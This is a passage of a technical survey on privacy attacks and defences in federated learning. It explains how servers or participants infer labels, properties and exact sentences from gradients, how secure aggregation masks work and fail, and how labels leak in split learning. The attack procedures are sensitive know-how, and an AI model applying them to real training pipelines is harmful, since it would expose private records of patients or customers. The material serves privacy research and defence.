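A participant computed one gradient on five sketches: a line, a circle, a square, a triangle and a star. Picking the five most negative entries gave four of the five labels. It missed the line because the model confidently mistook the triangle for a line, which pushed the total probability for "line" across the five sketches slightly above one. A search over all 252 possible sets of five labels found the right set, but only when a weight in the scoring rule was between about 0.0008 and 0.019. The test also used the sketches that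 the model found hardest, which gives large gradients and unusual confusions.

### Properties that have nothing to do with the task

An update can also reveal traits that the model was never meant to learn. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) studied a model trained to tell men from women in photographs. They could infer whether the people in another participant's training photos wore glasses, which was uncorrelated with gender in their data. They explain that neural networks form internal representations of many features, including some irrelevant to the task.

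In the passive attack, the attacker collects photographs of people with and without glasses and computes gradients for batches of each kind on the current shared model. It trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart, then applies it to the victim's update. The attacker does not need to send any false messages.

Melis and colleagues also detected whether a particular person appeared in a batch of photographs, even when half the photographs showed other people. The AUC was 0.9, meaning that a batch with the person ranked above a batch without them 90% of the time. From updates computed on healthcare reviews, they inferred the reviewed doctor's specialty with perfect accuracy. Successive updates can also reveal when a change occurs, such as a participant starting to see a certain kind of doctor.

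Differential privacy for single records doesn't prevent this attack, because the trait belongs to many records at once. A guarantee that covers everything a participant contributes would limit the attack, but in their experiments, which had few participants, the noise it required stopped the model from learning.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) describes an older version of property inference, in which the attacker trains "shadow" models on data with and without a property and then learns to distinguish the finished models. It argues that the attack reveals more in federated learning if a participant's data concern only one or a few people, because a property of the dataset is then practically a fact about a person. *FedMeNF* (2025) tests a similar case, in which each participant trains on pictures of its own car. The server generates a picture from a participant's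 local model and tries to classify the car as a saloon, SUV or coupe.

Recent attacks on the class mix use the same idea, but infer percentages instead of a yes-or-no property. In Ma and colleagues' attack, the server first estimates how many records the participant has by adjusting the size of a simulated participant's dataset until its gradients are about as large as the real participant's. It then simulates hundreds of participants of that size with different class mixes, and records how well each one's model recognises each class after every round. It trains a second network to infer the mix from these records. To estimate the real participant's mix, the server tests the participant's uploaded models on public data and gives the results to this network.

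On unevenly distributed image and news data, the errors across all classes added up to between 0.06 and 0.11. A total of 0.10 means the estimate puts 5% of the records in the wrong class. Adding noise for differential privacy made both the estimate and the model less accurate. At a privacy setting of ε = 5, the total error was about 0.15 and the model was 86% accurate. At ε = 1, which requires much more noise, the error was about 0.25 and accuracy fell to 50%. The server can also add the same noise to its simulated participants, so that the second network learns to allow for it.

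In *Fed-Listing*, Nakarmi, Son and colleagues (2026) trained an attack network on simulated participants' last-layer updates over 50 rounds. The models classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. When participants held a random mix of classes, the total error was between 0.09 and 0.23, out of a possible 2. When a participant held only one class, the error was between 0.86 and 1.68, and random guessing did better on two of the four datasets. Nakarmi and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as strong for single-class participants.

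The attacker simulated participants using a reserved fifth of the same datasets. When it used artificial data instead, the errors for random mixes rose to between 0.29 and 0.71. A server that can't obtain data resembling the hospitals' would therefore learn less from this attack, although the bias formula would still work for a first gradient on an untrained model.

### What the other participants can see

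Because every participant receives the new model, it can work out the combined update and subtract its own part.

In the earlier example, the model's only weight moved from 2.0 to 1.92 with a learning rate of 0.1, so hospital A knows that the average gradient was 0.8. Its own gradient was 1 and counted for 60%, so A contributed 0.6. B and C together contributed the remaining 0.2 (0.3 × 2 = 0.6 from B and 0.1 × −4 = −0.4 from C), but A cannot tell how much came from each. If A and B pooled their views, they could calculate C's gradient exactly.

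If only A and C had taken part, A could have done the same alone. The attacker in Melis and colleagues' work is a participant. With two participants, it sees the other's update as the server does, but with more it sees only the sum of the others' updates. Their attacks on images became weaker with more than about a dozen participants, but with 30 participants the attacker could still identify many review authors. Even when an attack succeeds, the attacker may not know which participant the information came from.

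Secure aggregation does not stop a participant from doing this subtraction, because it hides individual updates only from the server and still produces the new model. A simulation proof doesn't rule it out either, just as it didn't stop the hospitals from subtracting their own numbers from a total.

Successive versions of the model also help with membership inference. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, point out that a participant can follow how the model's output for a particular record changes from one version to the next. They also mention that when a few organisations train together, one of them may run the server. That organisation then sees every individual update unless the others use secure aggregation.

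How much an attacker can infer about labels from a sum depends on how many participants contributed to it. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested this with sketches from up to ten participants, each taking one step. They treated the server as the attacker, but a participant could use the same combined gradient.

| Participants | Sketches | Labels counted correctly | Score for assuming an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
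| 1 | 8 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 12 | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 28 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 56 | 75.0% | 80.0% |

With five or more participants, the attacker would have done better ignoring the gradient and assuming an even mix. But in every test with two or more participants, the attack correctly assigned no sketches to the two classes that nobody held. The test may understate what a sum reveals about ordinary data, because the method compares the sum with typical sketches and the private sketches were again unusually hard. *Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (2019) had earlier proposed using changes in the global model to estimate how many participants hold a given label. That approach relies on the same label causing similar changes wherever it occurs.

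Participants may also try to generate each other's data. *LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) considers an honest-but-curious participant who uploads accurate updates and privately trains an image generator against the global model. Melis and colleagues argue that the best-known attack of this kind produces typical members of a class, which resemble the training images only if all its members look alike, as with handwritten nines or photographs of one person. They found no evidence that it could distinguish a training image from any other image of the same class. They also class it as an active attack, because the attacker interferes with the training.

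The attacker in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* also interferes, by manipulating its own gradients to make its peers' data easier to reconstruct, so it is malicious in the sense used here. The usual defences against bad updates may even increase the leak.

### Recovering other participants' sentences

Exact recovery of text from a sum of many participants' gradients seemed infeasible for a participant until November 2026, when Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues achieved it in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*. The abstract refers to a "malicious client", but the threat model describes an honest-but-curious one. Like every other client, it computes a gradient on its own text, uploads it, and receives the model before and after the round. It then runs the attack entirely on its own computer.

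With $c$ participants and a plain average $G$ of their gradients, the client subtracts its own gradient $G_{\text{own}}$ to get the average of the others:

$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}.$$

It then works on $R$ as follows.

1. It lists the tokens that the others used. In many language models, the gradient for the table of input embeddings is zero for every token that did not occur.
2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, one token at a time. It prefers continuations that match the gradient of the output layer and that the language model itself considers likely.
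3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have caused, and accepts the candidate only if that gradient appears in $R$ at a consistent strength for several of its tokens, including one near the end.
4. It subtracts the gradients of all accepted sentences from $R$ and starts again, until it finds nothing new.

Subtracting each recovered sentence makes the others easier to find, which is also the purpose of subtraction in Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's cascade. In one test, four participants each contributed 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes found another 49. The paper reports 100% precision, meaning that every sentence the attack accepted was real.

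Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of sentences from sums with up to four times as many tokens as the server-side text attack DAGER can handle. DAGER recovered no complete sentence in any of their tests, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because DAGER cannot recover the last token of a sentence, so it gets no credit even when it finds all the others. Their attack still did better in almost every setting on measures that reward partial matches.

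The attack also takes little compute. With 32 sentences of up to eight tokens, it took 34 to 69 seconds on one graphics processor and recovered at least 90% of them. With 64 sentences of up to 16 tokens, it took 11 to 19 minutes.

The results depend on short texts and modest numbers of participants. Recovery fell to a little over 40% with 512 short sentences in the sum, and towards zero in much larger sums. With emails, the attack recovered everything at length limits of 16 to 48 tokens, but only 80% of the sentences it accepted were real at 64 tokens, and only 67% at 96 tokens. A doctor's note can easily be longer than 96 tokens. The attacker also cannot tell from the sum which participant a sentence came from, although a name in the text might reveal this.

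The full attack works on models whose attention and feed-forward parts process the same input side by side, such as Pythia and GPT-J. Many language models, including GPT-2, run these parts one after the other. On GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across all tests, 38 of them correct. The reduced version also recovered seven of 32 sentences from the larger Mistral-7B.

Shrikanth and colleagues report that changing the number of local steps and the learning rate made no difference in 20 configurations. This is surprising because the attack subtracts gradients computed on the model from the start of the round, and those gradients should no longer match if participants' weights move far during local training. Their threat model has each participant send a single raw gradient, so the result may not apply to hospitals that train for hundreds of steps before reporting.

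Limiting the size of the gradients did not affect the attack. The attack failed completely when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the combined gradient before updating the model, but Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might succeed.

Every level of random noise they tested also reduced exact recovery to zero. A later attack may overcome this, since TIGER largely overcame the same weakness in DAGER. Li and colleagues explain that noise the server adds after combining the updates protects participants from one another, but not from the server, which has already seen the original updates.

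## What the server learns when it sees only the sum of the updates

Most of the server's attacks so far need one participant's update on its own. Secure aggregation hides individual updates by showing the server only their sum. In the ideal functionality of *Distributed HDMM* (2025), a system for answering statistical questions about distributed data, every participant gives its numbers to the trusted outsider, which then gives the total to the server.

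The hospitals could compute this total with the secret shares described earlier, but each would have to message every other and stay until the end. Phones can reach each other only through the server, and many drop out partway through a round. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed the standard protocol for these conditions in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017) and proved it secure against both honest-but-curious and malicious servers, no matter which participants drop out.

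### Masks that cancel

Suppose each hospital's update is a single number: 3 for A, 5 for B and 9 for C. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number that the server doesn't know: 4 for A and B, −2 for A and C, and 7 for B and C. In every pair, the hospital whose letter comes first in the alphabet adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
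|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 4 − 2 | 5 |
| B | 5 | − 4 + 7 | 8 |
| C | 9 | + 2 − 7 | 4 |
| Sum | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The server receives 5, 8 and 4 and adds them to get 17. It can't recover the individual updates, because updates of 10, 6 and 1 with pairwise masks of −5, 0 and −3 would have produced the same three messages. To get a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its update by its share of the records before masking it.

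Real updates have thousands or millions of entries, and each entry needs its own mask. Each pair of participants agrees only on a short random seed, which both expand into the same long list of masks. They agree on the seed through a key exchange that stays secret even if the server reads every message. The arithmetic is modulo a large number, so a masked entry looks uniformly random. Participants must first turn their updates into whole numbers, which they can do by limiting their range, scaling them and rounding them, according to *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016).

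### Participants who drop out

Suppose C's connection fails before it sends its 4. The server has 5 and 8, which add up to 13, but A's and B's updates add up to 8. The extra 5 is the sum of the masks they share with C (−2 and 7), which C's message would have cancelled. To prepare for this, every participant splits its seeds into secret shares at the start and distributes them among the others. When C drops out, A and B send the server their shares of C's seeds, and the server rebuilds the two masks and subtracts them.

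This repair creates a risk if C's message was only late. The server would have C's 4 and both of C's masks, and could compute C's update as 4 − 2 + 7 = 9. Each participant therefore adds another mask that it shares with nobody, as *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) explains. If C's private mask is 6, C sends 10 instead of 4. A server that rebuilds the pairwise masks gets 15, and can't recover the update without knowing the 6.

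The participants also hold shares of each other's private seeds. At the end, they give the server the pairwise seeds of everyone who dropped out and the private seeds of everyone who stayed, but never both for the same participant. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) lists five rounds of communication in the original protocol: the participants advertise keys, share seeds, send masked updates, check that they agree on who is still there, and unmask the total. The server has to report honestly and consistently who dropped out. Requiring shares from more than half of the participants helps, because the server can't give two separate groups different lists of dropouts and get enough shares from both.

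With 1,000 participants there are 499,500 pairs, so later protocols have each participant share masks with only a few others. *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) uses no masks. Each participant splits its update into shares and sends them to a small committee of other participants. Each committee member adds up the shares it receives and sends the server only the result, which is a share of the total. *DISAGG* reports running 4.6 times as fast as the previous best protocol for updates of 100,000 numbers from 100,000 phones. The server draws the committee at random, but if it instead filled the committee with accomplices, it could read every update.

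### Which coalitions the masks withstand

If A colludes with the server, the two know the masks 4 and −2 and can remove them from B's and C's messages, which leaves 12 for B and 2 for C. The mask of 7 between B and C still hides both updates, so the coalition learns only their sum, 14. A mask shared by two honest participants protects both unless the coalition collects enough secret shares to rebuild the seed.

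A protocol that requires more shares to rebuild a seed can resist more colluders, but it also needs more participants to stay. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a scheme for $N$ participants where up to $T$ may collude with the server and up to $N-T-1$ may drop out during the final unmasking step. With ten participants and four colluders, up to five can drop out.

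If A and B both collude with the server, no threshold protects C, because the coalition can subtract A's and B's updates from the total to get C's. Secure aggregation protects a participant only if at least one other participant stays out of the coalition and contributes an update the coalition can't predict.

### The sum as one large batch

If four participants each compute a gradient on 32 records, the average of their gradients is exactly the gradient of one batch of 128 records. An attack that works on large batches therefore also works on sums of small ones. The cascade of subtractions described earlier separated batches of that size and could separate this sum under the same conditions. The attack that let one participant recover the others' sentences also starts from a sum, so an honest-but-curious server could run it. Like that participant, the server could not tell from the sum whose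 records it had recovered.

### How much the sum reveals on average

*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives upper limits on how much the sum reveals about one participant's update. The limits are on mutual information, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, which is measured in bits or nats. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

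For one round of FedSGD with $N$ participants and batches of $B$ records, the bound is

$$I \le \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\ln\frac{N}{N-1}.$$

Here $d^*$ is the rank of the gradient covariance, the number of independent directions in which the gradient varies between batches. The constant $C$ depends on how the gradients are distributed.

The logarithm comes from treating the updates as Gaussian with equal variance. In any one direction, the sum has $N$ times the variance of one update. If the server knew the target's update, $N-1$ times that variance would remain. The sum therefore reveals half the logarithm of $N/(N-1)$ in each of the $d^*$ directions. The term with $C$ allows for gradients that aren't quite Gaussian, and it shrinks with larger batches because averages over more records are closer to Gaussian.

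For $d^* = 1{,}000$ and 20 participants, the logarithmic term is 500 × ln(20/19) = 25.6 nats. It is 0.5 nats with 1,000 participants and 203 nats with three. Both terms of the bound fall roughly as one over the number of participants and grow in proportion to the rank. Adding weights to a model doesn't raise the bound unless the gradients also vary in more directions.

Participants who drop out or collude with the server don't count towards $N$. If nine of the 20 collude, the logarithmic term rises from 25.6 to 47.7 nats, and it becomes infinite if only one honest participant is left. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

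The proof makes several assumptions:

- All participants' data come from the same distribution.
- Each participant sends the gradient of a single step.
- The gradient's entries become independent once one removes the correlations between them, or their distribution meets a similar technical condition.
- The loss is smooth, which is how Elkordy and colleagues justify the independence, and which excludes networks with ReLU.

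The value of $C$ is also unknown, so 25.6 nats is only part of the limit. Ngo, Östman and colleagues object in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) that nobody can compute the bound without knowing $C$.

Elkordy and colleagues also measured the leak with a neural network trained to estimate mutual information. With more than 20 participants and batches of 32 images, the sum from one round revealed less than 5% of the information in a participant's batch of small colour photographs, and less than 2% for handwritten digits. With batches of 16, the figures were around 12% and 4%. Adding participants also reduced the leak when their data differed, a case the proof doesn't cover. The models were small, with fewer than 90,000 weights.

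Leaking even a small percentage of the information in a batch can reveal a lot about one record. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that one of the colour photographs contains 1,403 bits, so a batch of 32 contains about 45,000. A leak of 5% would be about 2,200 bits, which could describe one photograph completely and reveal nothing about the other 31.

### Telling two updates apart

Differential privacy sets a standard for the worst case instead of the average. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

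$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

If δ is zero, replacing one record can make an output at most 1.11 times as likely when ε is 0.1, and at most 148 times as likely when ε is 5. δ is a small allowance for exceptions to these limits. The definition can also protect everything a participant contributes, if $D$ and $D'$ differ in that participant's entire dataset.

Ngo and colleagues asked whether secure aggregation meets this standard without added noise, since the other participants' updates might act as noise. They gave the server the sum from a single round and two candidate updates for one participant, and the server had to decide which candidate the participant had sent. It simulated 25,000 updates to estimate how updates usually vary, then subtracted each candidate from the sum and checked which remainder was more plausible.

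Ngo and colleagues ran the test on ADULT, a table of 30,162 people with 104 features, and on EMNIST Digits, which has 280,000 images of handwritten digits. They divided each dataset evenly among 100 participants, of whom 60, 70 or 90 took part in the round. The models were single-layer networks with 210 weights for ADULT and 7,850 for EMNIST Digits. On ADULT, the server could keep the rates of wrongly choosing the first candidate and wrongly choosing the second both down to 0.5% at once. Both error rates were even lower on EMNIST Digits. Ngo and colleagues cite a standard reference in which 7% for both already counts as no privacy. Increasing the number of participants from 60 to 90 improved privacy very little.

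On the ADULT dataset, secure aggregation did not satisfy differential privacy even at ε = 7, unless δ was above 0.1. An ε of 7 already lets the probability of an output differ by a factor of about 1,100 between two possible inputs. The test used the first round, when the server has the least information.

Even so many other updates fail to hide one because each update has many weights. Suppose two candidate updates differ in every entry by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, and the noise is independent across entries. From one entry, the server would guess the wrong candidate 48% of the time. With 100 entries, it would be wrong 31% of the time, and with 7,850, about five times in a million.

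Ngo and colleagues derive a general rule for a model with $d$ weights and $n$ other participants. If updates can point in any direction up to some maximum size, the two candidate updates that are easiest to tell apart differ by at least $2\sqrt{d/n}$ standard deviations of the noise. The model with 7,850 weights would need at least 31,400 other participants to reduce this difference to one standard deviation, and the server would still guess right 69% of the time.

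The attack is narrower than the membership inference in the paper's title, because the server only has to decide which of two complete updates a party sent. Ngo and colleagues also searched thousands of simulated updates for the pair easiest to distinguish. To learn whether hospital C had trained on one particular patient, the server would have to tell apart two updates that might be almost identical.

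### Directions in which nobody else varies

The two results are compatible because choosing between two candidates takes only one bit. For the model with 7,850 weights and 60 participants, the logarithmic term in Elkordy and colleagues' bound could be as high as 66 nats, or 95 bits. That would be a tiny part of the information in a participant's images, but far more than the server needs to choose between the candidates.

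The average also hides rare cases in which the sum exposes one participant's data exactly. Suppose the hospitals train a linear regression on a table with a column for the use of a rare drug, and only one patient, at C, takes it. Every other patient has a zero in that column and so contributes zero to its gradient entry. That entry in the sum therefore comes from C's patient alone, however many hospitals take part.

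Elkordy and colleagues give a similar example but consider it very unlikely in practice. Two of them, Zhang and Psounis, later examined when secure aggregation could give a worst-case guarantee. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024), they prove that the guarantee requires any replacement record's gradient to be a weighted sum of gradients that the participants' existing records already produce. Otherwise the sum can take a value that would have been impossible with the original record, which no finite ε allows.

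They also found conditions under which secure aggregation does give such a guarantee. Each participant has to combine its records' gradients using normally distributed random weights, and the updates have to vary in every direction. ε is then roughly inversely proportional to the variance in the direction where the updates vary least, which is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix.

If the variance in some direction is zero, the covariance matrix is singular and the guarantee fails. This always happens when a model has more weights than the participants have records. With 10,000 patients and a network of 100,000 weights, the updates can vary in at most 10,000 directions, so at least 90,000 have no noise. Elkordy and colleagues' bound counts only the directions in which the updates vary, and it assumes that everyone's data come from the same distribution, so that nobody's gradient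 points in any other direction. A worst-case guarantee must also cover a patient whose gradient points in a direction without noise.

### Subtracting one round from another

The server receives a new sum in every round of training, often from different participants. Suppose the updates of hospitals A, B and C stay at 3, 5 and 9 for three rounds, and a different hospital misses each round. The server receives 8 from A and B, 12 from A and C, and 14 from B and C. These add up to 34, which is twice the total of all three updates, so that total is 17. Subtracting each pair's sum from 17 gives the missing hospital's update, which is 9 for C, 5 for B and 3 for A.

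Real updates change from round to round, so the server can only estimate each participant's average update, by finding the values that best fit the sums from all rounds. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) introduced this attack. The server normally knows who took part in each round because it chose them, but the original method can also infer who took part from other information.

Estimating every entry of every participant's update produces many errors, which add up. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) reduces the problem to estimating one number per participant. The server uses its own data to choose weights for an update's entries so that their weighted sum, the participant's score, tends to be high if the participant trained on a certain record and low if it did not. Applying these weights to the sum of the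 updates gives the sum of the participants' scores. The server can then separate the scores over many rounds, as it separated 3, 5 and 9.

Kerkouche and colleagues tested this with 50 participants, ten of whom took part in each of 300 rounds. Five of the 50 had the target image in their data, and the server had to identify them. The paper reports the F1 score, which combines how many of the participants the server named had the image with how many of the five it found. Naming everybody would score 0.18, and the method scored up to 0.86. It was less accurate when participants had more records or when there were more participants.

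The server followed the protocol, so nobody could have detected the attack. The same method can also identify participants who sabotage the training, which an honest organiser might find useful.

Separating the scores takes at least as many rounds as there are participants, and this method needed about twice that number. An organiser with millions of phones that each join a few rounds would not have enough sums. If all three hospitals take part in every round, the server can't separate their updates by subtracting one sum from another. The most exposed participants belong to a group of perhaps 50 or 100 from which the server picks a different subset each round.

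### Adding noise inside the sum

Participants can get a worst-case guarantee by adding random noise. Each first clips its update, shrinking it if it is longer than an agreed limit. With a limit of 1, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping limits how much any one participant can change the sum, which determines how much noise the sum needs. To protect single records rather than whole participants, participants clip each record's gradient.

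Suppose the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 10, and there are 100 participants. If the participants trust the server, it can see their updates and then add the noise itself. If they don't, and they have no secure aggregation, each must add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to its own update. The noise in the sum then has a standard deviation of 100, because the variances add up. With secure aggregation, the server never sees an individual update, so each participant can add noise with a standard deviation of only 1, which gives the sum the required 10.

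Colluding participants know their own noise and can subtract it. If half of the 100 collude with the server, the noise falls from 10 to 7.1. To keep it at 10, every participant must add 1.4 instead of 1, which raises the noise in the server's total above the 10 that would be enough if nobody colluded. Dropouts reduce the noise in the same way. Among the three hospitals, C needs protection even if A and B collude with the institute, so it has to add the full 10 itself. If all three do this, secure aggregation doesn't reduce the noise any of them must add.

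Each round reveals a little more, and in the worst case the values of ε add up, so 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 could give a total ε of 10.

Noise makes the model less accurate. Elkordy and colleagues trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits with 1,000 participants. Accuracy was below 50% at ε = 10 and above 90% at ε = 5,000, which guarantees practically no privacy. The measured leak was below 0.05% in both cases. They took this as an argument for relying on more participants instead of more noise.

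However, the test overstates the harm done by the noise. Elkordy and colleagues clipped the total instead of each participant's update, so the noise stayed the same regardless of the number of participants. An equally small average leak is also weak evidence of how much the server learns about a patient like the one on the rare drug.

Zhang and Psounis tried to add less noise by using the variation that updates already have. Each participant finds the directions in which its update varies too little and adds noise only there. With 50 participants and handwritten digits, this gave a more accurate model than adding equal noise in every direction to updates from ordinary random batches. The model was less accurate than one trained with every participant using all its records in each step and adding equal noise, and the method needed heavy computation with the covariance matrix.

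In *DDP-SA* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), each participant adds noise to its gradient, splits the result into shares and sends one share to each of several intermediate servers. These servers add up the shares they receive and pass the sums to a main server, which can reconstruct only the noisy total. An attacker would have to control every intermediate server to recover one participant's gradient, which would still contain the noise. Wei and colleagues report much higher accuracy than with local noise alone.

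According to the survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), noise does the most damage for participants with little data, for rare classes, and where participants' data differ widely. Hospital C has little data, with 1,000 patients, and patients with rare diseases belong to rare classes.

### Hiding entries with too few contributors

Secure aggregation can also hide entries of the sum to which only one participant contributed a nonzero value. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that reveals an entry to the server only if at least $t$ participants contributed a nonzero value to it.

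Each participant adds an extra mask to its non-zero entries, having agreed on the mask with a small group of other users, the decryptors. The server collects a list of each participant's non-zero positions and passes the lists to the decryptors. They count the contributors to each entry and give the server the total mask only for entries with at least $t$ contributors. In the rare drug example, C would be the only contributor, so with $t = 2$ the entry would stay masked. If the server forges the lists to inflate the count, the total it receives includes masks that nobody added, so the entry remains unreadable.

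Suimon and colleagues designed this for malicious servers, which can alter the model so that only the victim's update is nonzero in certain entries. But entries with a single contributor also occur when everyone follows the protocol, as with the drug or with a neuron that responds to only one record. The later discussion of how the assumptions fail covers malicious servers, including those that send participants different models or invent participants.

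To save time, the method covers only some fully connected layers, which make up 5 to 40% of the update depending on the model. Suimon and colleagues found the overhead acceptable and the effect on the model's performance minimal. The method doesn't address property or label inference or provide differential privacy, since an entry with exactly $t$ contributors still appears without noise.

It also shows the server and the decryptors which entries each participant filled. Suimon and colleagues consider this a minor risk, but it would be a serious one in the table of word embeddings, where the non-zero rows typically correspond to the words in a participant's text.

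## What parties learn when they hold different features of the same people

Secure aggregation works in horizontal learning because the server needs only the sum of the updates. Vertical learning has no such sum to conceal individual data, because each embedding and each returned gradient corresponds to one person, and the party that receives it knows who that person is.

Suppose a bank wants to predict which of its borrowers will default. It knows their age, income and repayment record, while an online retailer knows how much they spend and how many parcels they return. The bank is the label party and the retailer is the feature party. Both follow the protocol, but the retailer's staff want to know who defaulted, and the bank's staff want to see the shopping records.

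### Finding the shared customers

Two companies training a model on different features of the same people first use private set intersection to find the customers they have in common, as in the *PyVertical* system (2021).

Private set intersection keeps the rest of each list private, but the overlap itself can be sensitive. If the bank has 60,000 borrowers, the retailer has 500,000 shoppers, and 20,000 people are on both lists, the retailer learns that 20,000 of its named customers have a loan, and the bank learns which of its borrowers shop there. The protocol can still be secure in the simulation sense, because the intersection is its prescribed output. The intersection also makes membership inference between the parties pointless, because every party already knows the IDs of all the training records (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical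 Federated Learning*).

*Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* (2021) proposes training on the union of the parties' lists. Each party makes up values for the people it doesn't know, so neither can tell which of its own customers the other also has. In this example the union contains 540,000 people, only 20,000 of whom have real data from both sides.

Another option is circuit-based set intersection, which gives the parties only secret shares of the matched records. Nobody sees which customers matched, so the non-matching rows have to stay in the table as hidden zeros. *IDCloak* (2025) reports that the extra rows can triple both training time and communication. A table with a row for each of the bank's 60,000 borrowers, for instance, is three times as long as a table of only the matches. The parties must also train on shares, because the ordinary method has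 the bank send the retailer the IDs in each batch.

Training on secret shares doesn't by itself hide which people are in both datasets. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes a system in which servers train on shares and reveal no intermediate values, but treats record matching as a separate problem and suggests private set intersection for it. If the bank and the retailer used ordinary private set intersection to match records, the retailer would still learn which of its customers have loans.

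### Labels from the returned gradients

In each training step, the retailer sends the bank an embedding for every customer in the batch, and the bank returns a gradient for each one. For a yes-or-no model, this gradient is

$$g = (p - y)\,\nabla h(z),$$

where $z$ is the customer's embedding and $h$ is the bank's upper part of the network, which turns the embedding into a score. The model predicts default with probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 if the customer defaulted and 0 otherwise. If the model gives everyone a 5% chance of default, $p - y$ is −0.95 for a defaulter and 0.05 for anyone else, so a defaulter's gradient is typically about 19 times as long.

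Here are five customers partway through training, with embeddings of two numbers. The retailer sees only the last two columns.

| Customer | Defaulted | $p$ | $p - y$ | $\nabla h(z)$ | Gradient returned | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.05 | 0.05 | (2, 1) | (0.10, 0.05) | 0.11 |
| 2 | yes | 0.05 | −0.95 | (1, 2) | (−0.95, −1.90) | 2.12 |
| 3 | no | 0.30 | 0.30 | (1, 2) | (0.30, 0.60) | 0.67 |
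| 4 | yes | 0.90 | −0.10 | (2, 1) | (−0.20, −0.10) | 0.22 |
| 5 | no | 0.10 | 0.10 | (1, 1) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.14 |

*Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to infer the labels from such gradients. The simpler one ranks customers by the length of their gradients. It easily picks out customer 2, but it ranks customer 3 above customer 4 because the model already expects customer 4 to default. The method works well when positive cases are harder to predict than negative ones, which is common in advertising and medicine. For example, purchases are hard to predict because people with no interest in a product never buy it, but even interested people buy it only some of the time.

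The other method uses the gradients' direction. Li and colleagues observed throughout training that the vectors $\nabla h(z)$ all lie within 90 degrees of one another, which they attribute to common activation functions such as ReLU. The sign of $p - y$ therefore determines which way a gradient points. The gradients for customers 2 and 4 point the opposite way from those for customers 1, 3 and 5. If the retailer knows that defaults are rarer than repayments, it can conclude that customers 2 and 4 defaulted.

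Li and colleagues measured the leak with the AUC, for which random guessing scores 0.5. On an advertising dataset, the length test scored above 0.9 at every step they plotted from the first 500, and the direction test scored 1. On images of skin lesions, both tests scored close to 1 throughout training. They gave the direction test the gradient of one known positive case in each batch, which is easier than counting the majority. The retailer can also read the labels from the gradients in its own first layer.

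Noise can hide the difference between the two groups. Li and colleagues proved a limit that covers every possible test, including ones nobody has invented. Let $D$ be the sum of the two KL divergences between the groups' noisy gradients, a measure of how different the two distributions are. If $D$ is below 4, no test can have an AUC above

$$\frac12 + \frac{\sqrt{D}}{2} - \frac{D}{8}.$$

For $D = 0.04$ the limit is 0.595, close to guessing. The paper's method, Marvell, looks for the noise that makes $D$ smallest for a given total amount of noise, and puts more of it along the line that separates the groups. Equal noise in every direction works much worse. On the skin images, the direction test stayed above 0.9 even with a large amount of equal noise, while Marvell brought it down to about 0.6. At Marvell's strongest setting, both tests were close to 0.5. The drawback is slower training and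 possibly a worse model, though Marvell almost always leaked less than equal noise did for the same model quality.

A simpler method adds noise along each gradient's own direction until its average length matches that of the longest gradient in the batch. For customer 1, this multiplies the gradient by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 19, which reverses its direction 48% of the time. Customer 2's gradient is the longest, so it gets no noise. The method matched Marvell in the tests and sometimes beat it, but Li and colleagues warn that other attacks may defeat it.

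### Encrypting the gradients

The bank can also encrypt $p - y$. In a logistic regression, the gradient for the retailer's weights is the sum over customers of $p - y$ times the retailer's features for that customer. The retailer can compute this sum from the encrypted values, add a random mask, and have the bank decrypt the result. After removing the mask, the retailer learns only the total for the batch.

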